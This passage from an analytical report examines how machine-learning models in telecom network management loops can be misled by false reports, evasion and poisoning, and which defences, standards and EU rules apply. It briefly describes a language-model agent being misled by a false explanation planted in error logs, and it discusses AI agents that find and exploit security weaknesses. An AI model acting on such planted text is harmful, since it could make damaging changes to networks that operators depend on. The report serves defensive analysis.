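A dishonest partner like the one in *Rogue Cell* has a clearer commercial motive, since it may earn money from the extra users for as long as the deception lasts. It can also count those users, so unlike the myopic attacker it learns which reports work. But its identity is known and it has a contract and a business to lose, so it would probably prefer small exaggerations that it could later explain as measurement errors.

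A tenant is in between. It can probe the loop through its own load, but it normally pays for the traffic it generates. Generating fake demand makes sense for a tenant only if harming a competitor, or receiving a payment under its own SLA, is worth more than the bill.

#### Text for language-model agents

The sceptics' evidence hardly applies to the attack in the "AI Oops" study, which didn't require gradients, a copy of the model or a break-in. The attack planted a false explanation in error logs, which is close to the simple tactics that Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues find real attackers prefer. The main obstacle to such an attack in telecoms is that few agents that can change a network appear to be in use.

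### AI and the cost of probing

An argument that attacks are unlikely because of their cost can become outdated when that cost falls. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) is about attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", software in which AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. Security teams built such tools to test their own systems. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the agency has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency attributes the lower costs largely to the availability of these tools, combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

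The agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and learn immediately from their failures. The security firm Infrawatch has found 8,105 computers running frameworks for such agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to many incidents, some at critical infrastructure operators, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026).

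Florian Roth, a security researcher whom Help Net Security cites, argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, but agents can study any organisation's custom software and forgotten interfaces in detail. In his view, being obscure or unusual no longer protects an organisation. If Roth is right, an operator should rely less on outsiders not knowing how its management system works.

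None of this is yet evidence of attacks on network models. The NCSC stresses that the weaknesses are not new, and the agents mostly exploit familiar ones such as leaked passwords and badly protected interfaces. AI has therefore made the simple methods easier too, which may give attackers even less reason to mislead a model. The agents are noisy and so easy to detect at present, but the NCSC warns that future tools may be built primarily for stealth.

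Probing a loop by trial and error takes money and time. Suppose one attempt in 200 succeeds. If each attempt takes $100 of an expert's time, a success costs $20,000 on average. If an AI agent can make an attempt for $1, a success costs $200, and many more targets become worthwhile. But the attacker must also wait for the loop to respond. If the loop runs every 15 minutes, 200 attempts one after another take 50 hours. If the attacker can test a forecaster only once a week, they take almost four years. AI can make attempts cheaper, but it can't make the operator's loop run faster. The attacker can shorten the wait only by testing from several accounts in parallel or on a good copy of the model.

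### Conditions for each type of attacker

The table lists the conditions that would make an attack on a network model more or less plausible. They are inferences from the experiments and incentives above, because there are no incident records to calculate rates from.

| Attacker | More plausible if | Less plausible if |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | The model trusts what phones report about themselves, and the attacker has many devices and wants disruption | The model uses values that only the operator sets, or averages over many users |
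| Paying tenant | Services share one pool of capacity, and SLA payments or harm to a rival exceed the cost of fake traffic | The tenant pays for all its traffic and gains nothing from a wrong forecast |
| Dishonest partner | Revenue depends on figures that the partner reports about itself | Someone else measures the same figures, and the contract punishes false ones |
| Outsider who plants text | A language-model agent reads public forms, tickets or logs and can make repairs | The agent reads only numbers or can't change anything |
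| Intruder in a network function | The intruder can falsify reports but can't issue commands, or wants the damage to look like a fault | The same access allows direct changes to the network |
| Application or model supplier | The operator can't inspect the training, and the supplier or a state behind it wants a hidden means of disruption | The supplier depends on repeat business and has no way to send the trigger |
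| State-backed group | It has time to steal and study a model, and wants an effect at a chosen moment | An ordinary break-in would achieve the same effect sooner |

For conventional models, a dishonest partner seems the most plausible attacker, because it has authorized access, a financial motive and a way to see whether the deception works. Subscribers also have access but usually lack the motive and the feedback. Intruders and states can do more damage, but they also have the most other ways to attack.

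States still deserve attention even if they rarely choose this method. ITPro reports that the NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on UK infrastructure within two years, probably by hostile states. A group that wants to disrupt a network during a crisis and leave its victim unsure whether an attack took place might accept the extra work of misleading a model. The Cloudflare engineers were uncertain for two hours in a case with no attacker, which suggests how valuable that doubt could be.

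## Which defences work, and against what?

An operator can check the data entering a closed loop, make the model harder to mislead, or limit what the loop may do with the model's output. The right choice depends on the attacker. A dishonest partner, for example, has a valid login and sends its reports over a permitted connection, so stricter access control does little to stop it.

### Authentic data can be false

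Authentication confirms which machine or application sent a report, and an integrity check confirms that nobody altered it on the way. Benzaid and Taleb recommend both for the interfaces of a ZSM system, together with encryption and narrow access rights. These measures stop an outsider who forges a fault event or edits stored training data, but they can't show whether a report from a compromised VNF is true.

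O-RAN requires certificates for applications, but Gajjar and colleagues point out that malicious code can lie dormant in a signed application, and that most controllers don't monitor what an application does after installation. They suggest adding this monitoring and regularly auditing access rights, but leave both to future work.

### Cross-checking against independent measurements

To find out whether a report is true, the operator needs a second measurement of the same thing from a source the attacker doesn't control. Suppose a cell wants to attract more users and therefore understates its load. The operator compares three figures for the same five minutes:

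| Source | Traffic (megabits per second) |
|---|---|
| The cell's own report | 200 |
| Total that the phones report receiving | 390 |
| Counter on the transport link that feeds the cell | 400 |

The figures from the phones and the transport link agree to within 3%, a gap that packet headers and timing could explain, so the cell's figure is almost certainly false. If the operator accepts differences of up to 5%, the cell could still report 380, but that would hide very little of its load.

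Cross-checking works only if the sources are independent. If the dishonest operator also runs the transport link, it can falsify two of the three figures, and a majority vote would then reject the accurate one. Cross-checking also doesn't detect a tenant's real but pointless traffic.

In *CrossCheck* (2026), Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues applied this idea to a large cloud provider's network, where a central controller chooses the paths traffic takes between routers. They studied the network's major outages over five years and found that more than a third began with incorrect inputs to the controller. In one, faulty software left out about a third of the available capacity. The existing checks looked for an empty network or region, so they missed the error.

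CrossCheck uses the fact that traffic entering a link or a router must also leave it. On 95% of links in the network studied, the counters at the two ends differed by less than 4%. CrossCheck collects several estimates of each link's load, some calculated from neighbouring links, and takes a weighted vote. It then compares the results with the traffic demand reported to the controller. A broken counter causes a mismatch in one place, whereas a false demand figure causes mismatches along the traffic's whole path.

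CrossCheck ran for four weeks alongside the live network, without influencing it. It raised no false alarms and caught the one known error, a bug that doubled all the demand figures for most of three days. In simulations of the same network, it detected every case in which at least 5% of the demand was missing. It also raised no false alarms when up to 30% of the counters wrongly read zero.

These errors were bugs, however, and were not designed to agree with one another. An attacker who controlled several neighbouring routers could make their counters agree with a false demand figure. CrossCheck also becomes more accurate as the number of links grows, but an E2E loop that receives a few summaries from each domain would gain little from this. A check takes about 10 seconds, which is fast enough for a loop that runs every few minutes but too slow for an xApp.

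Even an imperfect check can stop amplification. In the scaling example, a reading stuck at 0.9 made capacity grow without limit. If cross-checking keeps every reading within 5% of the true value, the attacker can raise capacity from 100 to at most 105.

### Training models on worst-case inputs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe a version of adversarial training, the defence that Benzaid and Taleb tried on their detector, as a minimisation problem. In the notation used for FGSM, it is:

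min over θ of E [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every feature of δ between -ε and ε

Here δ is the change to the input and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximisation searches for the change that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss under those changes. Training alternates between the two, so each version of the model is trained on attacks made for it. If each search takes ten steps, training needs roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

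The three-feature detector had the score 2x₁ - x₂ + 0.5x₃ - 1. Changing each feature by up to 0.25 could lower the score by as much as 0.875, enough to hide a flood that scored 0.8. Suppose training instead produces a detector with the score 2x₁ - 1, which uses only the packet rate. The flood still scores 0.8, but the same changes can now lower its score by at most 0.5, so the detector catches it.

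The new detector can cause the loop to block honest customers' traffic. For example, a legitimate flow with the features (0.6, 0.9, 0.1) has a fairly high packet rate but very varied packet sizes. It scored -0.65 on the old detector and scores 0.2 on the new one, so the loop would now block it.

#### Results on network data

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tested 15 models on a large collection of network flows. It applied eight attack methods to one neural network, then used the resulting altered flows against every model. On average, 56% of these flows passed as normal traffic. Adversarial training reduced this to 25%, though the improvement varied between methods.

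This result qualifies Benzaid and Taleb's warning that adversarial training fails against black-box attacks. Most of the models faced attacks prepared on a different model, and adversarial training still more than halved the attacks' success rate. But the models had trained on the same eight attack methods, and the attacker didn't adapt to the retrained versions.

Combining ordinary models helped little. When several of the most accurate models voted or another model combined their outputs, 52% to 60% of the altered flows still got through, probably because the models shared weaknesses.

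Gajjar and colleagues tested an attacker who copied the protected interference xApp. Adversarial training increased the average size of the changes the attacker had to make by 0.16 on their measure, but the attack still worked. For the power-saving rApp, they gave the defence an advantage by training it on examples from the attacker's own substitute model. The defence lowered the attack's success rate, but not to zero.

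*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026) tested defences on road-traffic forecasters and found that adversarial training protected only against the attack used in training. A separate detector of altered inputs worked across attacks, even when the attacker took it into account.

#### New attacks and false alarms

A detector that resists altered versions of known attacks may still miss a new attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained four detectors using ordinary training on a corrected version of CICIDS2017. The attacker could alter only the 42 features that a sender can influence, and could at most roughly double the value of a typical one. Under the strongest of these attacks, the detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of the altered flows.

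Zaro then removed one family of attacks at a time, such as port scans, from the training data and tested the detectors on that family. Average detection fell to 76.2% for the best model and 22.8% for the worst.

Anomaly detection did not solve this problem in Zaro's tests. It learns only what normal traffic looks like and flags whatever differs from it, so a new attack can pass if it resembles normal traffic closely enough. Lowering the alarm threshold to catch such attacks would also flag more legitimate traffic.

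Zaro set every detector to flag about 1% of normal flows. At that rate, a loop that checks a million normal flows an hour and blocks every flow it flags would cut off about 10,000 legitimate connections an hour. When Zaro trained three of the detectors on earlier traffic and tested them on later traffic, the false-alarm rate rose to between 1.4% and 1.6%, so an operator would have to keep adjusting the threshold.

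### Limiting the influence of poisoned data

Robust aggregation, using the median or similar rules described earlier, can stop a single participant in federated learning who sends absurd values. It works less well against several who cooperate. Suppose eight honest base stations send the values 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 for a parameter, so the median is 9.5. If two fake stations both send 13, which an honest station also sent, the median of all ten values rises to 10.5. In the next round, the honest stations start from the shifted model and the fake stations push the parameter upward again.

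The honest stations' own training pulls the model back, so the final error depends on the number of fakes and how much the honest stations differ. If the honest values had all been between 9.4 and 9.6, the same two fakes could hardly have moved the median. The number of fakes also mattered in the Milan experiment, where taking the median almost worked against 5% fakes but failed against 20%.

An operator that trains a model on its own stored data can limit each record's influence in a similar way. In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) split the training data into 15 parts, trained a model on each and let the models vote. Each record belongs to only one part, so a poisoned record can corrupt only one vote. If the models vote eleven to four, the attacker has to change at least four votes to reverse the result.

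The test used a standard set of small photographs rather than data from the paper's own subject area. With up to 15% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded on fewer than 1% of the targeted images, but with 40% poisoned it succeeded on 28%. Overall accuracy was only about 80%, because each model learned from less data. Splitting the data into 500 parts cut accuracy to about 50% and raised energy use by more than 10%.

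The operator can also check for poisoning before putting a model into service. According to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024), poisoning is easy to detect in tests if the data are stable and the model rarely changes. Mobile networks often meet neither condition. ETSI suggests measuring a classifier's performance on each class separately, since a good overall score can hide damage to one class. It also warns that protecting the supply chain of training data can be infeasible when attackers are active.

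### Two recommended defences that had already failed

In 2020, Benzaid and Taleb also recommended defensive distillation and defence GANs. They wrote that distillation had proved effective against white-box attacks and that defence GANs resist both white-box and black-box attacks. Researchers had broken both defences before the article appeared, so this advice is unreliable.

In defensive distillation, a second network learns from the first network's output probabilities instead of the original labels. This makes the scores inside the second network very large, so its probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1. A tiny change to the input hardly affects them, so gradient methods such as FGSM get no useful direction. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scaled the scores back down and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The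 modified attack produced the attacker's chosen label for 96.4% of the images. The new attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

Gajjar and colleagues found the same with radio data. For the interference xApp, the attacker had to increase the average change by only 0.05 against distillation, compared with 0.16 against adversarial training.

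A defence GAN uses a generative network, trained to produce normal data, to replace each input with the closest example the network can generate. This should remove an attacker's changes. Athalye and colleagues found misleading inputs that the generator could produce itself, so a perfect replacement step would leave them unaltered. The real step is imperfect and did alter them, so the researchers built another attack, which succeeded 45% of the time on images of handwritten digits.

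The researchers examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, including the defence GAN. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. Adversarial training held up better. One version kept 47% accuracy on small photographs under a level of attack that reduced several other defences to 0%, though 47% is still far too low for a model that acts alone.

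### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Many of these defences looked strong because their designers had tested them against attacks that the defences happened to disrupt. Athalye and colleagues argue that every defence should be tested against an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the completed defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) makes the same argument for language models and notes that many academic evaluations still use non-adaptive attacks.

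An operator can't count on attackers not knowing the defence. A supplier, a former employee or someone with a stolen copy of the software may know it in detail, and others can learn about it by trial and error. MARRS, the detector of rogue cells, has not yet been tested against an attacker who knows how it works.

When a defence is tested against several attacks, Athalye and colleagues suggest counting an input as a success for the attacker if any of the attacks fools the model on it. Suppose one attack fools the model on 30% of inputs and another on a different 30%. The highest success rate of any single attack is 30%, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on 60%.

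They also list signs that a test has failed to find the model's real weaknesses. If FGSM's single step does more damage than a method with many small steps, the longer search has probably got stuck. If unlimited changes to the input don't always fool the model, the attack needs improving.

### Limiting what the loop can do

A limit on actions works regardless of why the model was wrong. Suppose the scaling loop may change capacity by at most 10% per step. The table shows how the loop responds to a reading stuck at 0.9 and to a real doubling of load from 70 to 140, for which the right capacity is 200. The table assumes the loop can measure full demand even when capacity is too low.

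| Step | False reading, no limit | False reading, 10% limit | Real surge, no limit | Real surge, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 129 | 110 | 200 | 110 |
| 2 | 165 | 121 | 200 | 121 |
| 3 | 213 | 133 | 200 | 133 |
| 4 | 273 | 146 | 200 | 146 |
| 5 | 351 | 161 | 200 | 161 |

With the limit, the false growth after five steps is 1.6 times instead of 3.5 times. But in a real surge, the limit leaves the service short of capacity until the fourth step, and the loop doesn't reach the right capacity until the eighth. An attacker could exploit this by causing a real surge.

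A step limit only slows the growth. After 25 steps, capacity would still be almost 11 times its original level. A capacity ceiling of 150 would stop the growth at the fifth step, but it would also limit capacity during the real surge to just above the load of 140.

Reductions need their own limits. With the reading stuck at 0.5, a 10% limit delays the shortage from the second step to the fourth. A minimum capacity of 80 would prevent the shortage but leave some equipment idle at night.

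Rate limits, which restrict how often a customer or application may send requests, slow an attacker who floods the ordering interface or probes a model, but one with several accounts can keep each below the limit. A waiting period after each change prevents the swings described earlier, but an attacker who learns its length can time a Yo-Yo attack to match it.

#### Trying a change before relying on it

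In a staged rollout, the loop applies a change to a small part of the network first, perhaps 5 cells out of 100, and compares those cells with the rest. If performance drops, automatic rollback restores the previous settings. This catches mistakes that soon cause visible harm. It misses a backdoor whose trigger arrives after the rollout, and it also delays useful changes.

Rollback also depends on measurements, so an attacker who falsifies them can keep a harmful change in place or make the loop undo a useful security fix. The operator should therefore judge a change by different measurements from those that prompted it, for example by measuring what users receive instead of relying on the cell's reports.

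A digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, lets the loop try a change without affecting customers. In the power-saving attack, a twin with accurate loads would have shown that switching off two busy cells overloads a third. But if the twin uses the same falsified loads as the rApp, it will predict that the change is safe. The operator also has to pay for the twin and keep it up to date, and a detailed simulation may take too long for a fast loop.

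#### Falling back to rules or people

If inputs are missing or contradict one another, the loop can switch to a fixed rule. In the connection-management experiment, the fixed rule did better than the trained xApp under the strongest attack, so switching to it would have limited the damage. But the rule does worse in normal conditions, so an attacker who could trigger the switch would still reduce the coverage rate by about 35% without having to fool the model.

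Human approval suits rare decisions with large effects. A loop that reviews 1,000 cells every 15 minutes makes 96,000 decisions a day, which is too many for people to check, so the operator has to choose which ones need approval, for example any that switch off several neighbouring cells. The reviewer also needs evidence from outside the loop, or may approve a convincing mistake. An audit can cover decisions that nobody had time to approve. Yang and colleagues list supervising and auditing ML decisions on privacy and security among the requirements for automated networks.

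### What each defence stops and misses

The costs in this table are qualitative because few of the studies measured them.

| Defence | Attack stopped | Attack missed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication and integrity checks | Forged senders, altered reports | False reports from a valid sender | Managing certificates and access rights |
| Cross-checking | A false report that independent sources contradict | Sources that cooperate; real but pointless traffic | Extra measurements, short delay |
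| Adversarial training | Altered inputs like those in training | Larger changes, unfamiliar methods | Computation, sometimes accuracy |
| Anomaly detection | Unusual inputs | Plausible inputs | False alarms |
| Robust aggregation | A few extreme participants | Many participants who cooperate | May ignore honest but unusual stations |
| Splitting data and voting | A small share of poisoned records | A large share | Accuracy, energy |
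| Step limits and ceilings | Runaway growth or reduction | Harm within the limits; failure to act | Slow or incomplete response to real surges |
| Rate limits and waiting periods | Rapid probing, swings after one false reading | Slow probing, well-timed bursts | Slower service and adaptation |
| Staged rollout and rollback | Changes that soon do visible harm | Delayed triggers, falsified results | Slower changes |
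| Digital twin | Harm that the simulation can predict | False data that also reach the twin | Building and updating the twin |
| Rule-based fallback | Continued use of a misled model | Attacks meant to trigger the fallback | Lower performance |
| Human approval | Rare, clearly wrong actions | Convincing false evidence | Staff time, delay |

### Harden the model or limit its output?

Benzaid and Taleb call the security of ML models paramount to their use in network management. The title of a 2023 paper discussed earlier, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, suggests the opposite priority.

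There is a strong case for limiting outputs when the danger is a drastic action. Adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of changes included in training, whereas a capacity ceiling holds whether the cause is evasion, poisoning, a software bug or a misled language-model agent. An engineer can also check a ceiling by reading one line of configuration. Fixed action lists for agents have the same advantage.

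Limits on automated actions don't help when the harm comes from inaction. If an attacker disguises a flood as normal traffic, the detector raises no alarm and there is no action to limit. The operator then needs a detector that is harder to evade or a second way to notice the attack, such as monitoring the target for a sudden rise in load.

Small errors within the limits can also cause large harm. In the earlier queue example, a forecast that was 8% too low made the average delay eight times as long, and a 10% limit would not have prevented this. An operator could set a tighter limit on reductions, but the loop would then save less money and energy.

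For loops that change capacity, routes or cells, the evidence supports starting with cross-checks and action limits, because they cover more causes of error and their effects are easier to predict. Hardening is the better first step for attack detectors and for models whose small errors break an SLA. The evidence for this order is indirect because the studies here tested one kind of defence at a time, mostly without a running loop. ETSI also notes that researchers are still investigating how defences against different attacks interfere with one another.

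### When the defence becomes a target

Benzaid and Taleb recommend using AI to protect management interfaces, but warn that AI introduces new vulnerabilities. Manca and colleagues, for example, evaded 5G core detectors. An operator who adds a learned detector to protect a learned controller must therefore defend both models.

An attacker may also want to trigger false alarms. If these alarms make the loop exclude an honest base station from joint training, block a customer or switch to a weaker rule, the attacker can use the defence to cause damage. Such an attack achieves more when the response to an alarm is more automatic.

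Losada and colleagues warn that a defence may also have a recognisable pattern of energy use, which an attacker could use to identify the method and choose an attack it handles badly. The attacker could also try to make the defence use as much energy as possible.

Simpler checks reduce these risks. CrossCheck's core has about 350 lines of code, runs separately from the controller and uses physical constraints on traffic instead of a trained model. But it still sets its alarm thresholds using data from a period when operators believe the network is healthy. In the live trial, this period lasted two weeks. An attacker who was already falsifying data during that period could make the thresholds too loose.

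## What do standards and law ask of operators?

An operator is free to choose most of its defences. ETSI's standards are voluntary, so they bind only a supplier or operator that claims conformance or promises it in a contract. EU law is compulsory, but its AI rules cover only some of the models in a network.

### Which ETSI documents are binding

ETSI's specifications and standards use "shall" for what a conforming system must do, while its reports only provide information. In its 2021 report on general security for zero-touch network and service management (ZSM), ETSI proposed 19 security capabilities for closed loops and left later work to adopt, merge or drop them. ETSI's *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); ZSM security aspects* (2024) turned the results of that work into requirements. In its 2026 study of closed-loop security, ETSI proposed further capabilities, all worded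 with "should".

Two other documents apply beyond ZSM: a report on AI in telecoms (ETSI, 2025) and a European Standard with baseline security requirements for any AI system (ETSI, 2025).

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GR ZSM 010 (2021) | ZSM security in general | Informs |
| GS ZSM 014 (2024) | ZSM security requirements and services | Binds those who claim conformance |
| TR 104 051 (2025) | AI in telecoms | Informs |
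| EN 304 223 (2025) | Baseline security for AI | Binds those who claim conformance |
| GR ZSM 017 (2026) | Closed-loop security | Informs |

The 2021 report also compared threats to AI with the countermeasures that ETSI's AI security group was developing. ETSI found no matching countermeasure for several threats, including the building of a substitute model, which many of the black-box attacks described earlier depend on.

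### Three requirements for AI models

For models already in service, the 2024 specification requires the ZSM framework to be able to analyse and predict threats to a model, evaluate how well it withstands attacks, and recommend or trigger a remedy. ETSI defines a service for each of these capabilities.

For a traffic forecaster, for instance, the analysis service collects the model's known weaknesses, samples of its inputs and outputs, and reports of successful attacks on similar models. It also checks whether the operator retrains the model. The service then predicts how likely an attack is and how much damage the attack would do, for example by breaking an SLA. If the risk exceeds what the operator tolerates, the service recommends a remedy, such as pausing the model or cleaning its training data.

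The evaluation service attacks the forecaster in an isolated test environment, for instance with poisoned data, and the analysis uses the results. The mitigation service then triggers the remedy, such as retraining the forecaster to remove a backdoor or hardening it against evasion.

The analysis relies partly on records of past attacks in similar settings. There appear to be no public records from telecom management loops, so its probabilities will be largely guesswork for now. The evaluation doesn't need such records, only the model and a set of attacks.

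#### Optional AI services, mandatory access control

Every capability of the three AI services is optional, including the ability to request a robustness report. Access control across domains is mandatory. Any ZSM deployment shall have six services for it, which cover the following tasks:

- managing identities and the rules for authentication
- authenticating users and services
- managing the rules for access
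- granting permissions
- collecting security logs
- auditing those logs

ETSI requires the framework to support robustness evaluation but marks the evaluation's capabilities as optional. This most likely means that the architecture must allow for these capabilities but a deployment may omit them. If so, an operator could buy a conforming system whose models have never been tested against a simulated attack.

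ETSI made these services optional for every loop. It could have required them for loops that use a model and exempted only those that run on fixed rules, which have no model to evaluate. As it stands, an operator who wants the tests has to put them in the purchase contract. The contract should also name the attacks, the size of the input changes and the result that counts as a pass, because the specification sets none of these.

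### Eleven requirements for closed loops

The specification also has eleven requirements for closed loops. The table groups them and shows whether each group would help against a compromised VNF that sends a false report about itself.

| What the framework shall be able to do | Number of requirements | Help against the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Detect, report and react to security incidents, including those between related loops | 4 | Only if something reveals the incident |
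| Protect personal data, credentials and management data | 3 | Little, because nobody has altered or stolen the data |
| Find vulnerabilities in a loop's components and recommend remedies | 2 | Some, if the operator counts a model's weaknesses as vulnerabilities |
| Protect the integrity and confidentiality of notifications | 1 | None, because the notification is intact |
| Detect deceptive or spoofed intents | 1 | None, because the report isn't an intent |

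Only the last requirement deals with deceptive content, and it covers requests that people or systems make to the loop, not the loop's own measurements. The first group may still be useful because ETSI counts a drop in a loop's performance as a possible incident. The framework should therefore react to the harm from a misled model even if it never identifies the false report.

One of the 19 capabilities proposed in 2021 would have let auditors trace AI decisions, but it isn't among the eleven. The mandatory logs record registrations, logins and access requests. After a fake fault event, they could show which VNF gained access to the reporting service, but they needn't record why the model attributed the fault to a link. *Polish presidency AI workshop* (Cadzow, 2025) lists a separate ETSI report on the traceability of AI models, but reports aren't binding. In 2026 ETSI named explanations of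 AI-driven security decisions as future work.

### Trust, access and exposure between loops

The 2026 study proposes three mechanisms for loops that work together across domains. All three adjust permissions while the loops are running.

Under the first, a superior loop that detects a possible SLA violation requests scores for its subordinates from a "Trust Engine". In ETSI's example, a loop with three anomaly alerts in 24 hours, delays of 200 milliseconds and a known software vulnerability scores 40 out of 100. Another, with 95% uptime, no breaches and delays of 50 milliseconds, scores 90. The superior loop isolates the low-scoring loop and lets the other route traffic. The isolated loop can fix its vulnerability and request a new score.

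The numbers are only illustrations, since 95% uptime would mean more than 18 days of downtime a year. A more serious problem with the design is that outsiders can influence some of the measurements. If a dishonest partner overloads an honest competitor's domain, delays there rise and the domain's trust score may fall. The superior loop could then move work from the honest domain to the dishonest one.

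Under the access control proposal, a loop gets only the permissions it needs for one task and loses them when the task ends. The integration fabric also checks the time, the place and the loop's current trust score. This would limit the damage from stolen credentials, which would often be useless outside the task.

The third mechanism controls which services a loop exposes to other loops. A sample rule exposes a domain's inventory to another loop in the hierarchy only if that loop's trust score is above 80 and nobody has declared a security incident. ETSI warns that exposing too little can also break an SLA, and that a loop may need to expose more during an emergency. Under the sample rule, an attacker who provokes a false alarm could block a superior loop's access to the inventory when it needs available resources for a repair.

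### Does the main countermeasure stop a permitted input?

The two threat tables in ETSI's 2026 study have 39 entries in total. For 13 of them, ETSI recommends integrity protection with strict access control, in nearly identical words. This is the only countermeasure listed for tampering with a loop's goal, the entry under which the text discusses the fake fault event.

Such protection stops an outsider from forging or altering the event, but it does not stop a compromised VNF, a tenant or a partner from sending misleading data over a permitted connection.

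For spoofing, ETSI adds behaviour analytics, which looks for users and systems that depart from their usual pattern. This might catch a VNF that suddenly sends dozens of fault events, but probably not one that sends a single plausible event. Testing the VNF directly would be more reliable, but it isn't recommended in either table.

ETSI seems aware that the work is incomplete. In 2021 it wrote that the ZSM framework "would provide capability to mitigate AI/ML related security risk", and the 2026 study lists almost the same sentence as future work.

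### ETSI's wider work on AI security

ETSI's 2025 report on AI in telecoms comes closer to the attacks in earlier sections. It describes how an attacker could mislead AI used for tasks such as anomaly detection, handovers and self-healing. For example, an attacker could cause a wrong diagnosis to distract engineers from a second attack, or poison a self-healing model so that its repairs leave a weakness open.

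Some of the report's advice is thin. To protect models that predict failures, it suggests robust training and combining several models, but combining models hardly helped in the tests on network flows described earlier. The report also treats SLA assurance, which runs from prediction to action, as having only the attacks and remedies of its separate parts, which leaves out amplification by the loop as a whole.

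#### Baseline requirements for any AI system

ETSI's European Standard is stricter and requires developers and operators to design AI systems that withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. They must also give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and prepare and test a recovery plan. Operators must test a system before deploying it, and an operator that builds its own models also has the developer's duties.

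Several safeguards that matter for a closed loop are only recommended. Operators "should" be able to restore a known good state, analyse their logs for signs of poisoning and watch for gradual changes in a model's behaviour. Human oversight is also only recommended, but if an operator relies on it to control a risk, the technical measures that support it become mandatory. For example, an operator that relies on engineers to approve large changes must give them working tools to do so.

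The standard doesn't define how strong an attack a system has to withstand. An operator could claim to meet it with a detector that resists changes of 0.01 to each feature or with one that resists changes of 0.25, although the second is far harder to evade.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards, but this didn't make it law. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the catalogue entry from Estonia's standards body, EVS, lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports.

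#### 3GPP and the O-RAN Alliance

3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks, has studied AI security in radio access, 5G services and network automation. ETSI lists all three studies. Like ETSI's reports, these studies aren't binding. However, Release 18 of 3GPP's main 5G security specification includes rules on which analytics functions may join federated learning and obtain one another's models. These rules should keep out fake participants like those in the Milan experiment, but not a real participant that an attacker has taken over.

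The O-RAN Alliance, the industry group behind O-RAN, has a security working group whose threat analysis covers poisoned training data, altered models and attacks through reused pre-trained models. Its requirements for application certificates and access rights address the malicious xApp more directly than the misreporting cell.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies its heaviest technical requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. In critical digital infrastructure, an AI system is high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing and operating that infrastructure. The list of digital infrastructure that the Act refers to includes public telecom networks, but most of the models in these networks are probably not safety components.

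According to the Act's recitals, which explain its articles, a safety component protects the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and safety, but is not needed for the infrastructure to work. One example is a fire alarm control system in a cloud computing centre. The recitals exclude components used only for cybersecurity, so the attack detector that Benzaid and Taleb tested would not count. A traffic forecaster or a power-saving rApp is used to improve efficiency, so it would normally not count either.

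The Act's definition also includes a component whose failure endangers health or safety. A power-saving model could arguably meet this definition if a mistake by the model would switch off the only cells that can carry emergency calls. An operator should get a legal assessment of such a model before relying on the general rule.

#### Robustness and human oversight

A high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for instance through backups or fail-safe plans. If it keeps learning after deployment, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs distort its later inputs. This duty could apply to a loop that trains on its own results, like the detector that learns from its own false alarms.

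The Act also requires protection against "unauthorised third parties" who try to change a system's behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The wording fits an intruder better than a partner with a valid login. The general duty of resilience is not limited to unauthorised parties, so it may be a better reason to check a partner's reports.

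The Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk and autonomy, but people don't have to approve every decision. A fast loop might meet this requirement with limits on its actions and a reliable way to pause it.

Most of these duties fall on the provider, which may be the operator if it builds a model for its own use. An operator that uses a supplier's system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months.

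#### The dates after the 2026 amendment

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. For critical infrastructure, it postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into products under EU safety law, such as machinery, they start on 2 August 2028.

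Older systems may remain exempt for longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already in service on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An operator might argue that retraining a model on new traffic doesn't change its design. If regulators accepted that argument, a loop installed in November 2027 could run for years without meeting the new requirements, even as its behaviour changed.

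The delay gives standards bodies time to write detailed rules. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to conform, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). But Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed and apply even if the standards are late.

### Cybersecurity law covers more of the network

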